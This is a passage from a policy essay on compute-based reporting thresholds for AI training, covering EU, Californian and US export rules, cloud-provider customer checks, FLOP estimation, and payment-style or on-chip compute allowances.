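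The two-week notification period can start before training does. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for a compute estimate before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the Commission may learn of a model months before it exists. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and explains how the developer estimated it.

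The compute total covers more than the main training run. If a developer has an existing model write 100 practice answers and trains the new model on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The total also includes fine-tuning and the compute used to train any older model whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) go into the new one. It excludes safety tests and experiments that only informed the researchers.

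In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, and the compute that trained the parent does not count towards the new model's total. The duty to notify applies to models on the EU market, so a company might sell a small distilled model without notifying anyone, even if its unreleased parent took far more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The Commission narrows this gap by also treating some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential for providing a service to others.

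The threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The developer has to meet the extra obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. This gives the Commission some discretion that a fixed payment threshold lacks. However, it could not designate a narrow model for designing viruses, because the category covers only general-purpose models.

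The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

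Banking history suggests that the year without fines is a poor guide to how developers will behave. Egan and Heim write that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

### Thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> in California and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish information about each new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. But no developer has to tell the state when it starts a large run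 or when it crosses 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to a reporting rule for training runs. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, an attempt to cover specialised models that need little compute. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report its location. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and federal law has had no equivalent requirement since.

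### Proposals for cloud providers to check their customers

Egan and Heim wanted the compute provider to carry out the checks. They suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and thought this would capture only a handful of models at the time. A customer above the threshold would have to show proof of incorporation, name its directors and owners, and describe in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access.

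Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of a tiered version, with a light identity check for every cloud customer and a thorough one above the compute threshold. This would combine their proposal with a 2021 executive order in which President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who opens an account, to combat hacking. The tiers resemble the digital yuan's wallet classes, except that even the lowest would involve an identity check.

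*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for cloud providers: they would secure models against theft, record who used how much compute, verify that customers follow the rules, and enforce those rules by refusing access. Airlines similarly keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. The paper treats reporting to the government separately. A provider could keep records that investigators see only after something has gone wrong, much as payment firms would keep the loading and unloading records of the digital euro.

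The US government took up part of this plan. As Heim and colleagues describe, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require US providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Domestic customers were exempt. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The 2021 order, which he did not revoke, also authorized the identity checks, but no final rule appears to have followed.

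California's legislature passed a domestic version, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The governor vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, does not require cloud providers to identify such customers.

### Customer checks under US export controls

Checks by providers have since returned through export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the US government's presumption that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. The government now reviews them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists KYC checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.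 (In this and similar titles below, "BIS" is the US bureau, not the Bank for International Settlements.) Exporters also have to give the bureau a list of any intended cloud users in China, Russia and six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. As described there, the requirement has no minimum size, so it has no private tier for small users.

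A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap, pointed out by Egan and Heim three years earlier, that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export. As a result, demand moved from buying chips to renting them, a version of the waterbed effect.

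Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent company is based there. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

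"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

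TPP measures the capacity of the chips, so a customer can exceed the limit on the first day without having trained anything. A customer with slightly fewer than 760 H100s could run them indefinitely without exceeding it. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, they would reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold in a little over a year and 10<sup>26</sup> in about ten years. The digital euro's holding limit has the same weakness. But a capacity limit is easier to apply, because the provider knows before the work begins how many chips it has agreed to supply.

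The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. Someone could presumably still rent from several unconnected companies.

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute | A notification within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Incident reports, but no notice of the run |
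| US remote-access rule | Chip exporter or data centre | Knowingly supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries | A licence application |

The American rule is the only one of the three that relies on the intermediary to know its customers. A data centre cannot tell which customers have a Chinese parent company without looking into who owns them, so many customers far below 12 million TPP may have to answer questions about their ownership. In the terms used for payments, these customers are confidential rather than anonymous, because the data centre knows who they are but does not report them to the government.

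### Converting chip-hours into FLOP

A provider's bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for turning this into compute:

*C = N × L × H × U*

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H each chip's peak speed. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the job achieves. At a utilisation of about 40%, an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 289 days on 10,000 chips. A run at the EU's threshold takes a tenth as long, or 29 days.

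The provider knows N, L and H from its own records but usually has to guess U, which falls when the network is slow, chips fail or the customer's code is inefficient. The table shows how much this guess matters for a customer billed for 69.4 million H100-hours.

| Utilisation | Compute behind the bill | Chip-hours needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 140 million | 585 |
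| 30% | 7.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 94 million | 390 |
| 40.4% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 69 million | 289 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 56 million | 234 |

If the provider assumes 40% utilisation and actual utilisation is between 30% and 50%, its estimate is off by about a quarter. The Commission allows developers an error of 30%, so the provider's estimate would be nearly as precise as the law requires the developer's to be. If actual utilisation were 20%, the provider would report twice the true amount of compute.

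Number formats are another source of error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, but an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If a provider does not know which format a customer uses, its estimate of the operations performed could be wrong by a factor of two.

The largest error comes from treating everything on the bill as one training run. Egan and Heim note that developers repeat and refine their work, so total usage may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer billed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could therefore have used only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the final run. The EU's rules would count some of the difference, such as compute used to generate training data that is kept private, but not exploratory research.

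These errors make chip-hours a poor way to show that a customer has crossed a threshold, but a good way to show that it has not. Even at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, with no time lost, reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 1.4 million chip-hours. A customer that has used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. The provider could leave all such customers alone without estimating utilisation or looking at their work.

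Developers can also estimate compute from the design of the model. For many language models it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider normally knows neither number, so the two methods are largely independent, and an authority that had both results could compare them. If a developer claimed 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for its model but was billed for 30 million H100-hours, enough for about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it would need to explain the difference. There might be a legitimate reason, such as having used most of those hours to serve customers.

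### Telling training from inference

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, for example, uses the same chips as training and can take as many of them. A company that kept 1,000 H100s busy for a year at the rate assumed above would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and could exceed the EU's threshold without training anything. A provider that reported customers based on chip-hours alone would therefore report many companies that only run a popular chatbot.

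Training and inference look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and work at a steady pace for weeks. Inference usually splits into many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how the customer wants the chips connected, and the chip-hours, all of which the provider generally knows from the order. They also mention network traffic patterns as a subject for research. None of this requires access to the customer's code or data.

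Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably develop ways to recognise large training runs from billing and basic technical data. They are less optimistic about finer details, such as what kind of data a customer trains on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, which a provider can't currently find out without seeing the code and data. "Confidential computing", in which special hardware protects a job from the provider, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now it reduces what providers can see, and some cloud companies sell it for that purpose.

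That was an assessment of what seemed feasible in 2024, and Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved problems. A developer could try to disguise a training run, for instance by varying its load to imitate a chatbot's daily usage pattern. This would waste expensive chip time, but a company determined to avoid attention might pay for it. Someone would have to test the methods on current workloads, including some whose owners were trying to hide them, to know how often a provider would be wrong.

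The line between training and inference has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is technically inference, and the chips that do it can look much like those running a chatbot. But under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate private training data counts towards the total. So a provider that correctly sorted every job into training or inference could still underestimate the compute that went into a model.

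This matters for privacy as well as accuracy. If technical signs are ambiguous, the provider has to ask the customer what it is doing or look more closely at the job. Asking seems the better first step, since a company with a genuine chatbot can easily point to it. If the job used fewer than 1.4 million chip-hours, the provider would not need to ask at all.

### Developers that own their chips

A developer that uses its own data centre doesn't bill anyone for the computing. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in partnership with, the companies that run the largest data centres. Google rents out chips and also trains leading models on its own, while Meta uses its computing mainly for itself. A reporting duty that covered only rented chips would miss some of the developers the government most wants to know about, and would give others a reason to buy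 chips instead of renting them.

Heim and colleagues would treat a company that uses its own compute as its own provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim are open to the same approach but expect that it would need new legal authority in the United States. It would keep the rules consistent, but the company would still have a conflict of interest because it would be checking itself, much like a bank that had to report its own money laundering.

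The revoked 2023 order partly addressed this problem with its register of large clusters. An authority that knows where a cluster is and how fast it runs can calculate the most compute it could deliver in a year, as a provider can from a bill. The register's threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth as large can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 289 days, so the register would have missed many clusters capable of reportable runs.

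The EU avoids this difficulty by placing the reporting duty on the developer, whoever owns the chips, but it then depends on developers to report honestly. Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing and that regulators lack ways to gather their own evidence. Cloud providers' records could supply some of that evidence for developers that rent chips. For developers that own their chips, the Commission would need inspections, leaks or technical measurements at the data centre.

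### How many runs are close to the line

Egan and Heim expected most AI customers to be far below the threshold and a few far above it, with almost none in between. They reasoned that leading models take vastly more compute than ordinary work, and that only a few companies can pay the tens of millions of dollars it costs. If they were right, errors in measuring chip-hours would hardly matter, because an estimate that is off by a factor of two would not misclassify a customer who is a hundred times below the threshold.

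Some training runs certainly fall in the lower group. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a university team with $50,000 can buy 25,000 hours, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is about 0.4% of the EU's compute threshold and 0.04% of California's.

The Commission's guidelines include eight examples of small commercial models, most with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters. Training each one took between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 15 to 130 times less than 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission chose them to illustrate models of about that size, so they don't show how many larger models there are.

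The upper group has grown. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, only a handful of models had reached GPT-4's level, but Egan and Heim expected more developers to pass it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had identified more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, only a few of which were likely to exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Both numbers must be higher by now, but an up-to-date public count is hard to find, partly because many developers no longer publish the details needed for an estimate.

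Cost helps to explain the change. At $2 an hour, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford. A start-up that spends $5 million gets 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and the same money would buy more if chips were cheaper. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, so there is probably still a wide gap between these start-ups and California's threshold. Cheaper chips will narrow that gap too if the threshold stays fixed.

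Egan and Heim's prediction therefore seems right about most customers but increasingly wrong about the companies near 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where measurement errors matter most. With the Commission's 30% margin, a developer that estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have exceeded the threshold. But counts of models are indirect evidence, because the prediction was about customers, and one customer may train several models or none. Cloud providers could test the prediction directly by publishing how many customers passed each of Egan and Heim's proposed warning levels (50%, 80% and 100% of the threshold) in a year, without naming them.

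## Turning payment allowances into compute allowances

A compute threshold already resembles the European Central Bank's voucher allowance. Under a reporting line of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, any developer could use compute up to that amount privately and would have to identify itself to use more. The payment designs suggest several ways to run such an allowance: equal amounts for everyone, an expiry date, a ban on transfers, automatic enforcement by software, and a limit built into a secure device. All of them would have to work even though nobody can be sure how large a training run will be until it ends.

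### Single payments and growing totals

When Alice asks to pay 130 units, the software has the amount before any money moves. If the AML authority rejects the payment, she still has her money.

A training run has no such moment, because the compute builds up over weeks or months, often under several orders. Egan and Heim point out that the total becomes clear only as the customer uses the compute. A developer may stop early if the results are poor or continue past the planned end if they are good.

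Past amounts also matter more for compute than for payments. Each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so last month's training still affects the model, whereas the 40 units Alice spent last month do not make this month's payment any larger. The relevant figure for a model is therefore its lifetime training compute.

The examples below use a model that takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. At about 40% utilisation, 58,000 H100s perform roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day, so they finish the run in 60 days. The run crosses the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold on day 50, when it is five-sixths complete.

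### Three providers and one model

Suppose a firm trains one model using three providers in turn, buying 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from each because none has enough free chips for the whole run. The firm is not trying to hide anything. Whether anyone notices that the run has passed the reporting threshold depends on how they count compute across the providers.

| Method of counting | Largest total | Share of the line | What the counter has to know |
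|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40% | The size of the order |
| Per provider | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40% | All the customer's orders with that provider |
| Across providers | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 120% | All the customer's orders with every provider |

The first two methods agree only because the firm placed a single order with each provider. If it had split each order in two, the per-order count would have fallen to 20%. Neither method would trigger even Egan and Heim's first warning, which is set at 50%.

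A provider can assess a single order without keeping any record of the buyer, but adding up a buyer's orders across providers requires a way to recognise that buyer at each one. The vouchers rely on each person enrolling only once, but no central body enrols cloud customers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something close to the third method for enforcing US export controls. Each provider would add up the FLOP it supplied to each customer, check the total against its bills and report it twice a year. Providers would also share information, much as banks share signs of fraud, because a customer could otherwise spread its work among them. Reporting twice a year is slow for tracking training runs. If the reports covered the periods to the end of June and December, a 60-day run that began in early March would finish two months before the first report was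 due.

Competition law is another obstacle. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust rules may restrict what rival providers can tell each other about customers. They are somewhat encouraged that US authorities accepted a similar arrangement for sharing information about cyber threats.

Even a perfect count across providers gives only the customer's total compute, which may be spread over several models. If the firm had trained three separate models, one with each provider, none would have come near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a good reason to ask the firm what it is training, but it does not prove that a reportable model exists.

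Deliberate splitting is a harder problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from modelling that determined developers could evade compute thresholds unless regulators also had other tools, such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### Resets and rolling windows

Vouchers expire so that people cannot save them up for one large private payment. The equivalent for compute would be a fresh allowance every quarter, with nothing carried over. However, a firm would then get a new allowance partway through any run that continued into the next quarter.

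Suppose the firm now uses a single provider and starts training on 2 March. It uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of the month and another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in April. With fixed quarters, the firm uses 60% of its allowance in the first quarter and 60% in the second, so it never exceeds it. With a rolling window, the provider calculates each day how much compute the firm has used over the previous 90 days. That total passes 10<sup>26</sup> on 20 April, the 50th day of training.

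A rolling window turns a limit on total compute into a limit on average speed, so a developer can stay under it by training slowly enough. With half as many chips, the firm would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day and take 120 days, and no 90-day period would contain more than 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The run would exceed the limit over a 12-month window, but so would any company that kept about 7,900 H100s busy all year, whatever it used them for. For a 90-day window, the equivalent is about 32,000 H100s.

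Allowances that expire therefore do not suit a rule about models. EU and Californian law both avoid the problem by applying the threshold to a model's total training compute, which never resets.

A limited form of expiry could still protect small customers. For example, a provider could delete its running total for any customer that used less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 an H100-hour. Over ten years, the deleted totals for such a customer would add up to less than a tenth of the reporting line. Most customers would then leave no lasting record in the scheme, although the provider might have to keep customers' bills for tax purposes.

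### Equal allowances for unequal companies and chips

An authority can set a flat voucher allowance without knowing how rich each person is. Likewise, a provider can apply a uniform compute threshold without judging a customer's size or purpose. The 2023 US order, since revoked, lost some of this simplicity because it set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. To apply that threshold, a provider would have to know what kind of data each customer was using.

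Equal allowances are harder to define for companies than for people, because a company can quickly set up subsidiaries. If every legal entity had its own allowance, a group would gain another with each subsidiary it created. The allowance would have to belong to the ultimate parent, as it does under the US rule on remote access to chips. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for detecting when one entity poses as several customers, which they expect most already do to enforce their own terms. They also expect some companies to hide their owners behind shell companies, as money launderers do.

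A university has the opposite problem, since one legal entity may contain hundreds of independent research groups. This would rarely matter, because 200 groups spending $50,000 each would together use about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 7% of the threshold.

Compute is also harder to measure in a uniform unit than money. An hour on one chip may deliver several times as many operations as an hour on another, so an allowance in chip-hours would favour customers with the newest chips. Counting FLOP corrects for speed but leaves the uncertainty about number formats.

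The total processing performance measure in the US export rule could avoid this problem. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so an H100 gets almost the same score in either format and the provider doesn't need to know which one the customer uses. Allowances measured this way would be easier for providers to apply, but they would no longer match the plain operation counts in EU and Californian law.

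Finally, a fixed compute allowance would let developers train more capable models each year as algorithms improve, whereas inflation reduces what people can buy within a fixed cash limit. Egan and Heim note that better algorithms could justify lowering the threshold, but that society might also become better at managing the risks, which could justify raising it. Equal allowances can work for compute if the rule adds up the compute used by related companies and an authority regularly reviews the size of the allowance.

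### Inference and fine-tuning

Alice uses her vouchers for almost only one kind of activity, but a compute allowance would have to cover very different activities that run on the same chips.

If every operation counted, any company with a popular product would use up its allowance on inference. Fine-tuning would be a milder problem. A company that fine-tuned a model for 100 clients, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each, would use a tenth of its allowance while adding very little to any single model.

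Leaving inference out requires a reliable way to recognise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. But the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested such software on people trying to fool it.

A newer experiment did include attempts to disguise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to measure the electric current flowing into a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. The coil needs no access to the chip's software or data. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current recorded while the chip was idle or running declared inference, and the model flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9%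 of the time segments that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. However, one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate, and a real system could wait for simultaneous alarms from many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. The results are promising, but the experiment recorded only 23.4 hours of current and needs to be repeated in a working data centre.

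Even perfect recognition of inference would not settle what to exempt, because some inference produces training material, as in reinforcement learning. Ansari also lists ways to improve a model that a limit on training compute can miss, such as letting the finished model use more compute for each answer.

An authority could instead ask the developer to account for its total computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version of this in which chips produce a certificate for each piece of work and the computing time it took. If an inspector knows how many chips the developer has and how long they ran, the times on the certificates must add up to that total, and any gap means undeclared work. However, the totals can still match if the developer mislabels the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer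 that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference while using all of it for one training run. Accounting and physical measurement would work better together, since measurement can check the labels.

### Transfers and resale

Users cannot give vouchers away, so a launderer cannot collect other people's. A compute rule could likewise bar companies from using each other's allowances, but this would be less effective because companies can transfer both the computing and the model.

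Some firms rent chips in bulk and sublet them. Suppose a reseller buys 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and divides it equally among 20 start-ups. The original provider sees one customer at twice the reporting threshold, although no start-up has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If one of the start-ups also rents directly from the provider, its two accounts will look unrelated. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate sublessors where relevant. It would be simpler to treat the reseller as a provider, with the same duty to count each customer's use. The original provider could then leave the resold compute out of the reseller's total.

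The sale of a half-trained model is harder to deal with. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and sells the weights to another, which adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, neither company exceeds its allowance, but the model's training has used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total. A ban on transferring allowances would not prevent this, because the seller transfers only the weights. The EU's rules count the compute used to train inherited weights, so they would catch this model if the buyer knew its history and reported it honestly.

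### Automatic enforcement and the cost of stopping

The voucher software processes small payments without anyone's approval. This approach also suits compute, because a provider's billing system can do the same for customers when the most compute they could use is below the reporting threshold.

Automatic enforcement at the threshold is much less attractive. If the billing system cut the firm off on day 50, it would already have spent about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the firm would not lose its work, but its 58,000 idle chips would cost $2.8 million a day while it sorted out the paperwork with the authority. A payment that fails a check costs the payer almost nothing by comparison.

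Stopping the run so late would also achieve little. The rule is meant to let the authority find out who is training a very large model, preferably before the model is finished. On day 50 the developer has a model with five-sixths of its planned training, and could use it as it is.

With a single provider, Egan and Heim's warnings would arrive on days 25 and 40, which leaves time for an identity check. A cut-off at 100% then makes sense as a penalty for a customer that has ignored both warnings. In the three-provider example, the firm's use stays below 50% at each provider, so none of them warns it or cuts it off.

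### Allowances built into chips

The digital euro would enforce its offline limits through a secure chip in the user's phone or card. Researchers have proposed for AI chips a similar mechanism that would also cover developers that own their hardware and so receive no bill. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one such design and uses the term "usage allowance".

The design would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each controlling an essential function, such as routing data. A circuit's allowance is zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the circuit generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches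 zero, the circuit stops working and the chip becomes useless.

This design enforces some of the voucher rules in hardware. A licence works only for the circuit that generated the random number, so nobody can transfer it to another chip or use it twice. Any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

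The licensing part has commercial precedents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget in FLOP and requiring a new licence once the budget is used up. The authority could then approve or refuse more compute according to the risks at the time.

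But a limit on each chip cannot be used to detect a large training run. Alice's phone holds the whole balance that the digital euro limits, whereas a training run is split across many chips. In the 60-day run, each H100 performs only about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A chip helping to train a leading model may use no more of its allowance than one used for two months on a university project.

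The chips would therefore have to add up the compute they use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each chip attach a "receipt" to its results, stating how much compute went into them. The next chip adds its own compute and passes the receipt on. Anyone with the final model's receipts could trace them back to the random numbers the model started from and calculate the total compute used over its lifetime.

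A simple running total would count some work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and returns the result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. To avoid this, each chip keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and updates an entry only when it receives a higher figure. A list of a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

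This method correctly counts the total compute used to train a model. In the three-provider example, the receipts would show 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> after the first provider, 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after the second and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the end. Neither quarterly resets nor a sale of the half-trained model would affect the total. The receipts need not name the developer, so they could record this total without identifying anyone.

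Their weak point is data from outside. A developer could stop a run, save the model and load it into a new run as if it were ordinary data, which would restart the count. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an auditor should vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or that the chips should accept such data only after a long delay. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a delay of three months, the paper estimates that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in stages. (Ten runs have only nine gaps, so the delays alone would total 27 months.) Under the same cap, the 60-day run would halt on day 50 and resume three months later, which would slow the developer down without revealing its identity.

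None of this is available yet. Ansari judges that on-chip metering needs more research and finds no working prototype. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging, and an owner with access to the chip's built-in software might be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists enforcing limits on compute use as an unsolved problem.

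Enforcing compute allowances on the chip could greatly reduce privacy. With vouchers, small payments need no permission, but Petrie's chips don't work until an authority approves, even for the smallest user. The authority could approve small requests automatically and without asking for names, but it would still have the power to refuse. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor the largest models could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same chips legitimately. For rented chips, the provider's billing already gives most of the same information with little further loss of privacy. Metering on the chip would be most useful in data centres that developers own.

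### Identifying the developer before day 50

The authority could identify the developer of the 60-day run earlier in several ways. The simplest is to require an estimate of total compute before a large run begins, as the EU does. The developer would tell the authority before the first day that it expected to use 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP across all its providers. Firms planning only small runs would not have to declare anything.

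The necessary information usually exists. Egan and Heim note that contracts often state the total amount of compute, that customers have to request large numbers of scarce chips ahead of time, and that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars normally involve a sales team. But a developer that honestly expected to use 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> might extend the run after good results, so the rules would need to require it to update its estimate. A dishonest developer could understate the total, and the authority would need the providers' records to detect this.

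Conditional unmasking would handle changed plans better. Each provider would store a sealed record of who used how much compute, and someone would open the records when the total passed the threshold. The authority could then trace the first two orders as well as the third. Neither the voucher prototype nor Tourbillon has such a mechanism, so the one for a compute rule would have to come from other payment designs.

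The scheme fits computing awkwardly. Adding up three sealed records requires knowing that they belong to the same customer, so the records need a common pseudonym. Only a few firms buy this much compute, so an observer might guess the customer's identity from the size of the orders alone. The customer would also not be unmasked until day 50 unless the condition were a lower total, such as half the threshold. And the scheme would keep sealed records on small customers, who gain nothing from it.

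The third remedy is to identify customers from their first large order. Suppose a provider had to give the authority the name of any customer whose orders with it exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. The firm in the example would exceed this with its first order of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, before training began. The rule would also cover any customer that ordered more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total from ten or fewer providers, because at least one of them must have sold it more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would have to report it.

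| Remedy | When the authority learns the firm's name | What it keeps on small customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared total | Before day 1 | Nothing | Plans may change or be false |
| Conditional unmasking at 10<sup>26</sup> | Day 50 | Sealed records | Late, and needs a shared pseudonym |
| Identified route above 10<sup>25</sup> per provider | Before day 1 | Nothing | Names firms that never reach 10<sup>26</sup> |

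The identified route intrudes unnecessarily on some firms' privacy, because the authority would receive the names of well-funded start-ups and companies with busy chatbots. The rule could limit this by requiring only a name and a contact at that stage, and further information only from customers whose combined orders approached 10<sup>26</sup>. A typical university team would still be far below the lower threshold.

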